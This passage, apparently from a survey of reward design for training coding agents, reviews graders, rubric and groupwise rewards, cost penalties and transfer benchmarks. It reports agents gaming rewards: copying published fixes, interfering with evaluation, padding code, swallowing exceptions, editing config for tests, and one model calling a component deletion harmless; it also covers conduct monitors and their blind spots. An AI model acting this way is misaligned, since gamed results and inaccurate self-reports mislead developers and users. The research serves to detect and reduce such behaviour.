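| SWE-RM only | 20.4% | 33.0% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Tests only | 20.0% | 33.3% | 18.5% | 30.0% |
| Poorly calibrated grader only | 12.0% | 21.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |

The combined reward scores highest on every benchmark, beating the next best by 1.2 to 2.4 points. The smaller margins are within the variation Snowflake found between runs of the same recipe, so they mean little individually. The test reward was also weaker than usual because it used only fail-to-pass tests, so a patch that broke existing features could still earn full marks. SWE-RM may have helped partly by catching such patches. The poor grader did far too much damage for chance to be a likely explanation, but it also had a lower AUC and was trained on only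 5,000 rollouts.

The combined reward is quality-graded in form because it can give two passing patches different scores. But SWE-RM learned to predict whether a patch passes tests, not whether it is concise. Among passing patches, it therefore gives the highest scores to those that look most likely to pass, which could include a defensive patch that looks thorough.

### Three demands on a grader

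The Qwen team's paper, *The Verification Horizon*, sets out three demands on a grader. Scalability means that it is cheap enough for the number of rollouts in training. Faithfulness means that its grades reflect what the user wanted. Robustness means that its grades stay accurate on unusual inputs and under pressure from a model that is learning to raise its score. In the team's view, most existing graders meet two of these demands:

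| Grader | Scalable | Faithful | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | yes | only in part | fairly |
| Language model | yes | yes | no |
| Human experts | no | yes | yes |

The ratings are rough. The rubric study suggests that a language model's grades are only partly faithful too, even when nobody trains on them.

As one remedy, the team uses a model to check training tasks instead of patches. An agent explores each repository and judges whether the request is clear and whether the tests match it. In one rejected task, the whole request was the words "do-while loop", but the tests also checked an unrelated operator. In another, the request was to fix an import error, but the tests covered only physics calculations.

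The agent was better at spotting unclear requests than tests that didn't match the request. When given examples and the developer's patch, its F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and missed cases) against human labels was 91% for clarity and 81% for matching tests. Training on the filtered tasks improved results on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro but made little difference on SWE-bench Verified. Snowflake's comparison of accepted and rejected tasks is consistent with these results.

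### Judging web pages by using them

A web page can run without errors and still look wrong or have buttons that do nothing. The Qwen team first graded pages with a static judge, a model that examines the source code and screenshots. It scores each page against a checklist of about 26 items covering features, content, appearance and ease of use.

On 671 tasks, this judge ranked eight models in nearly the same order as human raters, with a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.91. When it compared two pages, however, it agreed with the human verdict only 34% to 41% of the time. Ties may explain some of the disagreement, but it still matters for reinforcement learning, which relies on the score of each page rather than an average over hundreds of pages. The version of the judge whose ranking of models was closest to the human one agreed least often in individual comparisons, which fits the pattern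 Shum and colleagues found.

When the team used static judges as the reward, the model learned to write longer and longer code because length raised its score. Kadam had warned of this length bias, which is the opposite of what a reward for concise patches should produce.

For the interactive judge, a planning model first writes a complete list of actions to try on the page, such as clicking a button, filling in a form or scrolling. A program carries them out in a real browser and records the result. The judge then scores frames from the recording, along with the source code, against the checklist. The model trained with this reward reached higher test scores, and its output length stayed stable.

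The team credits the use of observed behavior, since extra code that changes nothing on the page earns no reward. But the judge still reads the source code, so the model may still have some incentive to pad it. This approach is harder to apply to unnecessary code in a repository, because a useless guard doesn't change the program's normal behavior.

### Monitoring the agent's conduct

The Qwen team added a monitor to discourage agents from copying published fixes or interfering with the evaluation. The monitor reads the record of each rollout, including commands, network access and opened files. If the record matches a known pattern of cheating, the algorithm penalizes the tokens involved.

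The team updates the patterns during training. At intervals, a reviewing agent examines recent rollouts, especially those that passed or set off the monitor, and looks for new tricks. Recurring ones join the list for the next round. In the results, a "clean" solution passes the tests without setting off the monitor, and a "hacked" one passes but sets it off. Adding the two gives the ordinary pass rate:

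| Benchmark | Clean, without monitor | Clean, with monitor | Hacked, without monitor | Hacked, with monitor | All passes, without monitor | All passes, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.5% | 65.0% | 41.4% | 0.7% | 77.8% | 65.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.7% | 66.3% | 23.8% | 0.8% | 74.5% | 67.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.4% | 50.3% | 20.6% | 0.1% | 54.0% | 50.4% |
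| Average | 40.2% | 60.5% | 28.6% | 0.6% | 68.8% | 61.1% |

On average, hacked solutions fell from 28.57% to 0.56% and clean ones rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The ordinary pass rate fell by almost 8 points, so a developer who looked only at test results would have chosen the model that produced more hacked solutions.

The 20-point rise in clean solutions probably overstates the gain in skill. The clean rate counts every hacked pass as a failure, but the unmonitored model might have solved some of those tasks legitimately if it had not found a shortcut. Its clean rate also dropped sharply late in training, so the gap depends on when the team stopped training. The same monitor sets the penalties and counts the violations, so a trick it misses would be counted as a clean solution. Human review of a sample of clean passes would show how often that happens.

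The monitor looks for illegitimate ways of passing the tests, so it would not flag an agent that legitimately fixes a bug but adds fifty unnecessary lines.

### Feedback from users and grades for whole projects

Users know best what they asked for, and they often object when an agent does something else. The Qwen team collected 125,528 sessions in which engineers at its company worked with a coding assistant. A model labelled each user reply as positive, neutral or negative about the assistant's previous turn. Excluding each session's opening request, 76.6% of replies were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive.

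The team then trained a model to make responses that drew positive replies more likely and those that drew negative replies less likely. It resolved 59.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% for a model that only imitated the responses. A judge model also scored six kinds of fault, including doing more than the user asked, and on resolved tasks all six scores improved, by between 0.5% and 6.8%. This is some evidence that feedback can reduce unrequested work, though the improvement is small and rests on a model's judgement.

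The team chose not to train a reward model on the replies because they expected the model to capture only part of what users want, and an agent to learn to exploit what it left out.

The team built an agent to evaluate programs written from scratch. It turns the specification into a checklist, tests the program and gives it a score. Early versions often read the code without running it, fixed bugs before grading the program or made excuses for failed tests. Better instructions raised the share of tasks on which the evaluator picked the best program from 57.9% to 67.4%. Even more detailed rules lowered it to 59.6%.

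The choice of model for this evaluator again depends on its use. Qwen 3.7 Plus picked the best program 67.3% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 54.5%. But programs that DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 8 or higher passed 61.1% of tests on average, compared with 59.5% for those that Qwen 3.7 Plus scored 8 or higher. This difference is small, but it shows no advantage for Qwen 3.7 Plus in filtering training data.

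In a training experiment, a model that started at 11.4% on the team's benchmark reached 23.5% after imitating about 9,000 programs that the evaluator had approved. It reached 21.6% with the same number of programs chosen at random, and 24.8% with all 19,050 programs, unfiltered. Selecting programs with the evaluator therefore helped, but slightly less than using about twice as many programs without it.

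### Does every fixed reward stop working?

*The Verification Horizon* concludes that no fixed reward can stay effective as models become more capable, so developers must keep improving their graders during training. It argues that every grader only approximates what users want, and that a stronger model is better at finding where the approximation fails. This is consistent with both the collapse in clean solutions without a monitor and the growth of code under static judges.

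Neither experiment tests the general claim directly. The team compared training with and without a monitor, but didn't compare a frozen monitor with an updated one. The interactive judge kept working throughout the training run in which static judges failed, with no reported need for updates. The paper also cites Rice's theorem, which rules out any single procedure that can decide a given non-trivial property of behavior for all programs, but doesn't rule out reliable checks on particular programs.

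Other fixed rewards, such as Snowflake's strengthened tests and Zhu and colleagues' penalty on edit size, kept working throughout their experiments. Those experiments used small models, so they don't show what a much stronger agent would do with more training.

A grader can also become less accurate without cheating by the agent. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) reports that models which learn to score unfinished rollouts can be sensitive to a change of agent or harness. Shum and colleagues got better results with rollouts from several models, which suggests that more varied training data can reduce this problem in advance. Deliberate exploitation is harder to prepare for, because examples of an exploit may not exist until the agent discovers it.

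## Reports from large training runs

Most controlled experiments so far have used small models. In autumn 2026, two companies described how they grade coding agents in much larger runs. Xiaomi grades the quality of patches that pass the tests, while Cognition keeps a pass-or-fail result and subtracts the cost of the rollout. Both companies were describing their own products.

### The cost of grading at scale

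*MiMo-V2.6* covers two models, Flash with 310 billion parameters and Pro with 1.02 trillion. Reinforcement learning cost about $0.9 million for Flash and $2.6 million for Pro. Each update uses 1,568 tasks with 16 rollouts per task, and 68% of the tasks involve coding.

For Pro, generating rollouts accounted for 43.8% of the cost, updating the model for 43.5%, and grading for the remaining 12.7%, or about $330,000. The grading figure probably includes design and office tasks, so grading code quality alone would have cost less.

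The Xiaomi team grades passing patches with two methods. It uses Groupwise Reward Synthesis (GRS) on some of the tasks that the model already solves often, and Groupwise Advantage Redistribution (GAR) on the remaining coding tasks.

### Rubrics written from several attempts

GRS starts before the main training run. For each selected task, the team collects several rollouts and has an agent study them together with the assignment and the repository. The agent looks for different approaches, repeated mistakes and useful habits, then writes two rubrics. The solution rubric covers the finished code, including whether it meets the requirements, handles relevant edge cases and fits the surrounding code. The behaviour rubric covers how the coding agent worked, such as whether it gathered evidence and checked the effects of its changes.

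The rollouts are only a source of ideas for the rubrics. If one successful attempt added a helper function, the rubric shouldn't require the others to add it. The agent can also include a requirement that every attempt missed, as long as the task supports it.

During training, a grader agent enters the environment of each new rollout and scores it against both rubrics. The reward is

R = test result × solution score × behaviour score

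where the test result is 1 or 0.

Suppose one rollout produces a concise patch after a disorganised investigation, scoring 0.9 for its solution and 0.6 for its behaviour. Another investigates carefully but writes a bloated patch, scoring 0.6 for its solution and 0.9 for its behaviour. Multiplying the scores gives both a reward of 0.54, so the better patch doesn't necessarily earn more. A behaviour rubric that rewards checking could also encourage the redundant test runs that Luo and colleagues call over-defence, unless it penalises repetition.

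GRS suits easy tasks because it can distinguish between rollouts that all pass, while GAR needs a group with both passes and failures. If the model solves a task 95% of the time, all 16 rollouts pass in 44% of groups, and the model would learn nothing from those groups under GAR. This is probably why the team divides the tasks by pass rate. For GRS to have this advantage, however, the sampler would have to select GRS groups by their final rewards rather than their test results.

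### Ranking the passing patches

GAR needs no rubric written in advance for each task. Once all 16 rollouts on a task have finished, a grader agent compares them in a shared workspace. According to Dong and colleagues, the grader first reads a summary of each turn and then opens the parts of the rollouts that need a closer look. It has to support any criticism by citing a place in the patch, an event in the rollout or the result of a check.

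The grader first looks for copied solutions and sets their reward to zero. It then gives each remaining passing patch a score from 1 to 5 on the five criteria introduced earlier, which have these weights:

W = 0.30 × approach + 0.25 × precision + 0.20 × minimality + 0.15 × side effects + 0.10 × consistency

The scores and any serious faults in the agent's conduct put the patch in one of three tiers. Within a tier, W gives a first ranking, which the grader can change if it has evidence. Each patch then gets a factor f that depends on its tier and rank. These are the values for Flash:

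| Tier | Which patches belong to it | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | At least 4 on every criterion, with no severe fault in the agent's conduct and no unresolved regression | 1 for the best, 0.9 for the others |
| 2 | All patches that belong in neither of the other tiers | From 0.85 for the best down to 0.4 for the worst |
| 3 | An unrequested rewrite, a workaround aimed at the tests, the lowest score for approach, or at most 2 for both minimality and side effects | 0.2 |

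Let A be the ordinary advantage, which is the test result minus the group's mean. The algorithm first multiplies the advantage of each passing patch by its factor. This removes some positive credit, so the algorithm scales all the passing patches back up by

λ = (sum of A over passing patches) / (sum of f × A over passing patches)

The new advantage is λ × f × A for a passing patch and A for a failing one. All passing patches start with the same A, so a passing patch gains credit if its factor f is above their average and loses credit if it is below.

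In practice, the team limits λ to 1.5 for Flash so that a few patches don't receive extreme credit. If the limit applies, the advantages no longer add up to zero, and the algorithm subtracts their mean from every rollout. The following example has four passes and twelve failures:

| Patch | Factor | Advantage from tests only | Advantage with GAR, no limit | Advantage with GAR and the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
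| Concise fix (tier 1) | 1 | +0.75 | +1.22 | +1.14 |
| Fix with redundant guards (best in tier 2) | 0.85 | +0.75 | +1.04 | +0.97 |
| Fix with guards and unrelated tidying (worst in tier 2) | 0.4 | +0.75 | +0.49 | +0.47 |
| Fix with an unrequested rewrite (tier 3) | 0.2 | +0.75 | +0.24 | +0.24 |
| Each failure | none | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.23 |

The patch with redundant guards gets more credit than it would from tests alone, because two of the other passing patches are worse. GAR can therefore strengthen a mildly defensive coding habit when the agent's other solutions are worse.

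The penalty for such a patch can also be small when the group contains a better one. Suppose a patch scores 2 for precision and minimality and 4 on the other criteria, which gives W = 3.1 and puts it in tier 2. If the only other passing patch is nearly perfect and in tier 1, the weaker patch gets a factor of 0.85 and the better one gets 1. The factor depends on rank within the tier, so the low W has no further effect. In a group of 16, the weaker patch would get an advantage of +0.80 and the better one +0.95, compared with +0.88 each from tests alone.

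The limit on λ also helps when only one rollout passes, because without it the formula would restore that patch's full credit however bad the patch was. If the only passing patch in a group of 16 belongs to tier 3, its advantage is +0.94 without the limit and +0.32 with it. A tier 2 patch in the same position keeps its full credit, because scaling that credit up from 0.85 requires a λ of only 1.18.

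The team first used Claude Opus 5 as the grader, which took about 2,000 seconds per group. It then replaced Opus with a fine-tuned version of its own model, Pro, from before reinforcement learning, which grades a group in about 600 seconds. Even then, grading every coding task in one large update one after another would take more than a week, so the team grades many groups at once while other rollouts are still running. If a grade is unusable, for instance because the ranking leaves out a passing patch, the algorithm uses the test results instead.

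### Training with and without groupwise grading

Dong and colleagues tested GAR on Flash by training one model with it and another with a binary reward. Both runs started from the same model, used only coding tasks and took 128 tasks per update. In a third run, the team reduced the credit of weaker passing patches but didn't redistribute it. These are the results on the DeepSWE benchmark after 28 updates, with three attempts per task:

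| Measure | Binary reward | Reduced credit without redistribution | GAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 50.2% | 56.2% | 62.2% |
| Turns per rollout | 132.3 | 143.5 | 111.6 |
| Tokens per rollout | 191,900 | 236,000 | 172,900 |

The 12-point gap between GAR and the binary reward exaggerates the usual difference, because it was measured when the team stopped the binary run over its rapid decline. Eight updates earlier, that run had solved 58.5% of the tasks, about 5 points below GAR's best result of 63.4%, which came after 44 updates. DeepSWE has only 113 tasks, and the team reports just one run with each method.

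With the binary reward, rollouts grew quickly and more of them hit the length limit before the agent finished. Much of the decline may therefore have come from unfinished rollouts rather than worse code. Results on SWE-bench Pro fit this explanation. The binary run's rollouts there averaged only 79,900 tokens at update 28, and its performance levelled off at about 59% instead of collapsing. The GAR run averaged 68,600 tokens at the same update and reached 62.5% after 52 updates.

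The third run had the imbalance described earlier, with more negative than positive credit. Over 30 updates, the model's entropy, which measures how random its choices of words are, rose from 0.359 to 0.905. In the run with redistribution, it rose from 0.358 to 0.513. The average training rollout started at about 47,000 tokens in both runs and grew to 114,100 without redistribution and 69,900 with it.

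But unbalanced credit can't fully explain the instability. The binary run deteriorated even though its positive and negative advantages always add up to zero. At update 28, it solved fewer tasks than the run with unbalanced credit.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of grading quality. The grader in the GAR run sets the reward for copied solutions to zero, and a binary reward without the grader does not, so some of the gain could come from discouraging copying. The runs are matched by number of updates rather than compute, so GAR also benefited from the extra compute used for grading.

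The binary run might have remained stable under Xiaomi's normal settings, even without any grading of quality. In these experiments, every token in a batch had the same weight, so a task with long rollouts had more influence on the update. The full-scale runs instead average within each task first, which, according to *MiMo-V2.6*, keeps responses from growing too quickly. They also use a length penalty.

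### Longer rollouts and defensive patches

Longer rollouts don't necessarily produce longer patches, since the patch is only a tiny part of what the agent writes. *MiMo-V2.6* addresses the patches separately and makes the most direct claim so far that training on tests alone encourages defensive code. Audits from a maintainer's point of view found that models trained without online grading increasingly did the following:

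- added branches for compatibility problems that might never occur
- made more functions and names available to other code than necessary
- caught exceptions and hid them
- relaxed checks on input
- changed configuration specifically for the evaluation

The team attributes these habits to pressure to pass more tests. This matches the earlier prediction that a binary reward favours extra code when it makes a pass more likely. Models trained with online grading tended to write smaller, more precise patches that stayed within the request.

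However, the team doesn't say how many patches the auditors read, how often each fault occurred or whether the auditors knew which model had written a patch. It also gives no count of changed lines for either model, so the claim about smaller patches rests on the auditors' general impression.

Dong and colleagues evaluated quality separately on 30 DeepSWE tasks. For each task, Claude Opus 5 compared up to three rollouts from each method without knowing which method had produced them. At update 28, the average quality score was 4.03 out of 5 with GAR and 3.70 with the binary reward. The improvements were clearest in precision, minimality and side effects.

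Part of that difference could reflect the higher pass rate, because the evaluation included failed attempts. When only passing patches were compared, which avoids this problem, GAR's patches had an average win rate of 69.8%. But the judge applied the same five criteria that GAR uses in training, and Claude Opus 5 had also been the grader in the first version of the method. The result shows that training made the patches do better on those criteria. Blind review by maintainers, as in METR's study, would better test whether people prefer them.

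### The full-scale runs

The large runs that produced the finished models combined coding with other kinds of task. During reinforcement learning, Pro's score on DeepSWE rose from 58.4% to 72.6% and Flash's from 48.7% to 65.7%. Training included GRS and GAR, but there was no matching run with a binary reward, so the results don't show how much either method contributed. The smaller experiments don't include a matched comparison for GRS either.

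*MiMo-V2.6* states in its abstract that groupwise grading steers the model towards shorter solutions, but token use generally rose along with the scores in the full-scale runs. Token use also rose in the GAR run on coding tasks, though more slowly than in the binary run. The evidence therefore supports the abstract's claim only relative to a binary reward, and only in that one experiment.

The length penalty makes it harder still to credit the grader with any saving in tokens. If ℓ is the number of tokens in a passing rollout and ℓ* is a reference length taken from the successful rollouts on the same task, the deduction is

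X × [clip((ℓ/ℓ* − 1 − δ) / (s − δ), 0, 1)]^γ

The clip function limits the fraction to between 0 and 1. X is the largest possible deduction, δ is the excess length the team tolerates, and s is the excess at which the deduction reaches X. The exponent γ controls how steeply the deduction rises. With invented values of X = 0.3, δ = 0.2, s = 1.2 and γ = 1, a rollout 60% longer than the reference would lose 0.12. The team says the penalty curbs the growth in tokens and improves generalisation, but does not compare results with and without it.

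Problems unrelated to the reward also interrupted training at this scale. The recorded causes were faulty GPU memory, crashed servers, overloaded memory and errors in scheduling rollouts. Pro once had to restart because the grader was unreachable over the network. A simple test suite on the same machine avoids this risk.

The one matched comparison for Pro tested the model's router, the component that decides which parts of the network process each token. The share of parts that received very little work grew from 0.5% to 22% within 20 updates when the team let training change the router, but stayed near 1% when the team froze it. The stable training of the final models is therefore not evidence for groupwise grading in particular.

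### Subtracting cost instead

If the main problem with a binary reward is that rollouts become too long, a developer could charge for length directly and leave out the quality grader. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes a reward of this kind. The company started from Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that had already undergone extensive reinforcement learning for coding, and trained it further with

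R = S − λₑ × C

where S is 1 if the rollout succeeds and 0 if it doesn't, and C is its cost. The weight λₑ depends on the effort level e, a setting with which users choose how much work the model puts into a task. (It has nothing to do with the λ in GAR.) Cognition trains all the effort levels in one run, whereas the developers of Kimi K3 trained separate models for different levels and domains and then combined them.

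Cognition chooses the weights by measuring how much the original model's success rate rises with extra spending at each effort level. Suppose that at medium effort, spending one more dollar per task raises the success rate by 10 percentage points. The weight is then 0.1 per dollar. Spending that dollar adds 0.1 to the expected reward for success and subtracts 0.1 for cost, so the model gains nothing from merely spending more or less. Its reward rises only if it solves more tasks for the same money or the same tasks for less. At high effort, an extra dollar usually buys less success, so the weight is lower.

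The formula treats two successful rollouts differently only if their costs differ. Suppose an agent has to fix a crash and λₑ is 0.1 per dollar:

| Rollout | Patch | Cost | Reward | Reward minus the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: adds guards where the crash occurs, without looking for the cause | 60 lines | $1 | 0.9 | +0.1 |
| B: traces the cause through several files and corrects it | 1 line | $3 | 0.7 | −0.1 |

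With a binary reward, both rollouts would earn 1. The cost penalty makes the sprawling patch more likely and the one-line fix less likely. Cognition subtracts a baseline weighted by length instead of a plain mean. If length is proportional to cost, that baseline would be 0.75 here, and rollout A would still score higher, with +0.15 against −0.05 for the other rollout.

A cheap rollout doesn't necessarily produce a small patch, because writing the patch accounts for little of the cost. At an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, writing 60 lines of about ten tokens each costs less than one cent. With the weight above, those lines lower the reward by 0.0009. Reading fewer files or skipping a test run saves far more. An agent may also save money by leaving out documentation or not looking for the same bug elsewhere, which makes the patch smaller but less complete. The penalty could still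 reduce over-editing indirectly, since an agent that doesn't start an unnecessary refactoring also avoids the cost of testing it.

The formula also subtracts cost whether or not the rollout succeeds. With a weight of 0.1, a success that costs $12 gets a reward of −0.2, while a failure that costs $1 gets −0.1. Such large differences in cost may be rare, but in a group where every rollout fails, the cheapest failure always gets the most credit. This could teach the agent to give up early on hard tasks. Xiaomi's length penalty avoids this because it applies only to successful rollouts, and only when enough rollouts succeed.

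### What changed in SWE-2

Users had complained that SWE-1.7, Cognition's predecessor to SWE-2, explored too much on simple tasks. On version 1.1 of FrontierCode, SWE-2 at medium effort averaged 53 steps per task, compared with 127 for SWE-1.7. It also scored higher and made its first real edit after a median of 18 steps instead of 48. But the two models have different base models, and SWE-2's has almost three times as many parameters. Cognition attributes part of the reduction in steps to greater intelligence, so we can't use the difference to measure the effect of the cost penalty.

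Kimi K3 is a better comparison because SWE-2 started from it. FrontierCode also grades scope and code quality, so it gives some indication of whether cheaper rollouts came with worse patches. On FrontierCode 1.1, SWE-2 scored 50.0% and Kimi K3 scored 44.2%.

This is again a before-and-after comparison on the company's own benchmark, and the reward was not the only change. Cognition used three times as many training environments as for SWE-1.7, and it used earlier checkpoints of SWE-2 to find and close gaps in its graders. It also added "instruction-following overlays" to tasks. An overlay could tell the agent to leave certain files alone. If the grader checks that instruction, breaking it makes S zero, so a pass-or-fail reward covers part of the requested scope. The 6-point gain could come from these additions as much as from the penalty.

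The cost of a rollout and the patch don't show whether the agent stayed within its mandate on the user's machine. In one case, SWE-2 couldn't reach a data source it needed, so it reconstructed the data from the history of a Slack channel. Cognition presents this as resourcefulness within the user's boundaries. The agent already had access to the channel, but whether the user would have expected it to read old messages for this purpose depends on the request.

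## Tests of transfer across different coding tasks

The large training runs measured most of their progress on one or two coding benchmarks. Users have other projects and other harnesses, and some want work that takes hours, so a developer needs to know whether habits learned in training survive such changes. Transfer can mean at least four things:

- **New repositories:** the agent does a familiar kind of task in a project it has not trained on.
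- **New task types:** an agent trained on bug fixes builds a feature or configures a server.
- **New harnesses:** the same model works with different tools, prompts and control loop.
- **Longer tasks:** the work takes hours instead of minutes.

Good results on all four would not show that graded feedback caused them, because more training of any kind can raise scores. To show that, researchers would need to do a matched training run with a binary reward and test the resulting model on the same new tasks.

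### Surge AI's reward

Mehta and colleagues at the data company Surge AI trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with one trillion parameters, on 1,700 expert-written tasks. In 1,000 of them, the agent changes a real repository to meet a list of separate requirements, such as edge cases, exact interfaces and behaviour that must stay the same, and hidden tests check them. In the other 700, the agent works on the command line to produce a specified result, and hidden checks inspect the machine's final state. The team made about one pass through the tasks and trained only a small set of added weights (LoRA).

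The reward is

R = gate × (requested checks passed / all requested checks)

where the gate is 1 if every pass-to-pass test still passes and 0 otherwise. A rollout that passes 3 of 12 requested checks earns 0.25. A rollout that passes all 12 but breaks one of 100 existing tests earns 0. The command-line tasks have no pass-to-pass tests, so the gate doesn't apply to them.

This reward can produce the same update as a binary one because the algorithm divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose one of eight rollouts passes all 137 checks on a task and the other seven pass 121 each. The rewards are 1 and 0.88 instead of 1 and 0, but either way the advantages are +2.65 for the complete solution and −0.38 for the others. Partial credit changes the update only if no rollout earns the full reward or if the group contains at least three different rewards. Mehta and colleagues don't report how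 many groups met either condition.

### Results on six benchmarks

The team tested the model before and after training on six benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What differs from training | Solved before | Solved after | Gain in points (95% interval) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | New tasks in the same format | 439 of 731 | 474 of 731 | 4.7 (−0.2 to 9.7) | 0.059 |
| DeepSWE | Larger features | 35 of 113 | 49 of 113 | 12.4 (−0.2 to 24.4) | 0.055 |
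| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | New harness | 60 of 89 | 73 of 89 | 14.6 (1.8 to 26.8) | 0.028 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | Harder, longer tasks with internet access | 1 of 74 | 8 of 66 | 10.7 (2.5 to 20.8) | 0.010 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | Revised version of Terminal-Bench 3 | 0 of 66 | 5 of 66 | 7.6 (0.6 to 16.5) | 0.029 |
| SWE-Marathon | New harness and multi-hour projects | 1 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 20.0 (−3.2 to 42.3) | 0.089 |

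The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if training had no effect. Three of the six intervals include zero, and the team didn't correct the individual p-values for testing several benchmarks. The combined evidence is stronger. The average gain is 7.0 points, with an interval of 3.0 to 11.0 (p < 0.001), when Terminal-Bench 3 and 4 are counted as one benchmark because they share most of their tasks. The combined p-value is 0.004 for the benchmarks released after the team collected its training data.

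As with CodeLift, these statistics don't cover differences between training runs. The team trained once and evaluated the trained model once on each benchmark.

The baselines for DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 2.1 come from public leaderboards. On DeepSWE, the team's own run of the original model solved 30 tasks, five fewer than the leaderboard figure, although both used the same harness. Against that run, the gain is 19 tasks (p = 0.008). The team has no baseline of its own for Terminal-Bench 2.1, so a difference in setup could account for part of the gain there or hide some of it.

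The evidence for the four kinds of transfer is uneven. SWE-bench Pro comes closest to testing transfer to new repositories, but the team checked only that no task appears in both training and evaluation, which doesn't rule out shared repositories. DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 3 provide reasonable evidence of transfer to larger and harder tasks. Only Terminal-Bench 2.1 and SWE-Marathon use unfamiliar harnesses, since the other four benchmarks run in mini-swe-agent, the simple command-line loop that the training harness imitates. SWE-Marathon is the only test of projects that can take an agent up to ten hours, and its result depends on four additional tasks.

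### Reading pairs of rollouts

Mehta and colleagues also read rollouts by the original and the trained model on the same tasks. The original model often came close to solving the tasks it failed. Among its 83 failed rollouts on DeepSWE, the median rollout passed 86% of the requested checks, and 84% of the rollouts broke no existing test.

One task listed 20 requirements for a web framework feature. Requirement 18 was to define two functions as methods of an object. The original model wrote nearly all of the feature but defined these functions on their own, and that one mistake made 16 of the 137 checks fail. The trained model defined them as methods and passed every check.

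Other failures came from weak testing. In one task, default parameter values had to work in both named and anonymous functions. The original model's solution handled only anonymous functions, and every test it wrote covered only those. The trained model started from the named-function example in the assignment and then tried several other forms.

In a third case, which concerns scope, the agent had to stop a website's layout from jumping while pages loaded, without losing visible elements. The original model stopped the jumping partly by deleting two components, and described the deletion as harmless in its final review. The trained model first listed what had to change and what had to stay, then kept both components.

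The trained model also found ways to check its work when no reference was available. To test a program that decompresses files, it wrote the matching compressor and checked that compressing and then decompressing a file returned the original.

These examples show what a better rollout can look like, but the team focused on tasks that the original model failed and the trained model passed, where the trained model is bound to look better. Reading a random sample of rollouts, including some from tasks that only the original model solved, would show whether the new behaviors are general and whether training introduced new faults.

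### No run with a binary reward

The experiment has no binary-reward control, so it can't show that partial credit or the gate produced the gains. Training with a binary reward on the same tasks might have worked just as well. The earlier experiments give no reason to expect worse results from a binary reward, since the plain pass rate never beat it and CodeLift's gains came from a more elaborate method.

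Mehta and colleagues connect each improvement to a feature of the training tasks. For instance, they link better testing to hidden graders, and the use of independent checks to the lack of a reference solution. But they note that most executable coding environments share these two features. A binary reward also gives the agent a reason to meet every requirement, because missing even one reduces the reward to zero.

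The gate protects existing behaviour but, like the other rewards based only on tests, doesn't penalise needless additions that break nothing. Some assignments include restrictions that the tests enforce, so the reward can discourage some unrequested changes. The team didn't measure patch size or code quality. A model that implements more of the requirements may need to write larger patches, so a line count alone wouldn't show whether it over-edits.

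The trained model took fewer steps, with the median falling from 150 to 98 on DeepSWE and from 102 to 78 on Terminal-Bench 3. The reward doesn't penalise length, and the algorithm ignores rollouts that hit the length limit, so the number of steps fell without any explicit reward for efficiency. Fewer steps don't necessarily mean lower cost, because a step can contain anything from a short command to thousands of tokens of reasoning. The medians also include failed rollouts, some of which may be shorter because the agent gave up earlier.

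### Xiaomi's results outside coding

The large runs in *MiMo-V2.6* combined coding with office work, visual design and security. These are some of the final scores, with the previous generation for comparison:

| Area | Benchmark | V2.5 Pro | V2.6 Flash | V2.6 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | DeepSWE | 19.0 | 67.9 | 71.9 |
| Coding | ProgramBench (rebuilding a program from its compiled form) | 12.5 | 26.0 | 26.5 |
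| General | AutomationBench (workflows across business applications) | 16.0 | 52.3 | 53.1 |
| General | Terminal-Bench 4 | 1.5 | 28.8 | 34.9 |
| Security | CyberGym (reproducing known vulnerabilities) | 40.0 | 95.1 | 94.0 |
| Security | ExploitGym (developing working exploits) | 0.2 | 6.0 | 17.8 |
| Visual | MiMo Visual Coding | not reported | 71.5 | 72.3 |

The models trained in all four areas, so the scores show that one run can improve several skills together, but not that practice in one area helped another. Reinforcement learning accounts for only part of the improvement. On DeepSWE, Pro already scored 58.4% before reinforcement learning began, so about 39 of the 53 points it gained over its predecessor came from earlier stages. After reinforcement learning, the model went through a further round of training with several specialised teachers, which also affected the final scores.

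The team used a different kind of grader in each area, as the Qwen team did for its coding tasks. In security, a simple rule checks whether the agent's input causes the right type of crash in the right place. For web design, a grader compares the rendered pages within a group. The team ranked passing patches and made the comparison with a binary reward only on coding tasks, so the scores in other areas don't show whether grading patch quality helps beyond coding.

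### A smaller model in seven harnesses

Xiaomi also released a 9-billion-parameter model, along with training tasks that other researchers can use. The team first trained Qwen3.5-9B to imitate rollouts by the larger MiMo models, then applied reinforcement learning separately in each area. These are some of the results:

| Area of training | Benchmark | Qwen3.5-9B | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
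|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | MiMo Code Bench (mini) | 19.5 | 51.6 | 59.9 |
| Coding | SWE-bench Verified | 60.0 | 61.1 | 66.2 |
| Coding | SWE-bench Pro | 32.0 | 44.6 | 47.6 |
| General | MiMo General Bench (mini) | 28.5 | 62.2 | 70.6 |
| General | AutomationBench | 5.0 | 30.3 | 33.1 |
| General | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 27.0 | 37.1 | 52.8 |
| Security | MiMo Cyber Bench (mini) | 5.7 | 31.3 | 47.0 |
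| Visual | MiMo Visual Coding (mini) | 61.7 | 64.0 | 72.4 |

The four "mini" benchmarks contain the same kinds of tasks as the training sets. In coding, reinforcement learning added 8.3 points on the mini benchmark but only 5.1 on SWE-bench Verified and 3.0 on SWE-bench Pro, which suggests that part of the improvement was specific to the training tasks.

Terminal-Bench 2.1 is an exception. The score on its command-line tasks rose by 15.7 points, even though the general training set focuses on knowledge work. This may be the clearest sign of transfer to a new task type in *MiMo-V2.6*, but the gain amounts to 14 more tasks solved out of 89 in a single run. A fuller test would evaluate all four specialised models in all four areas, since the published results cover each model only in its own area.

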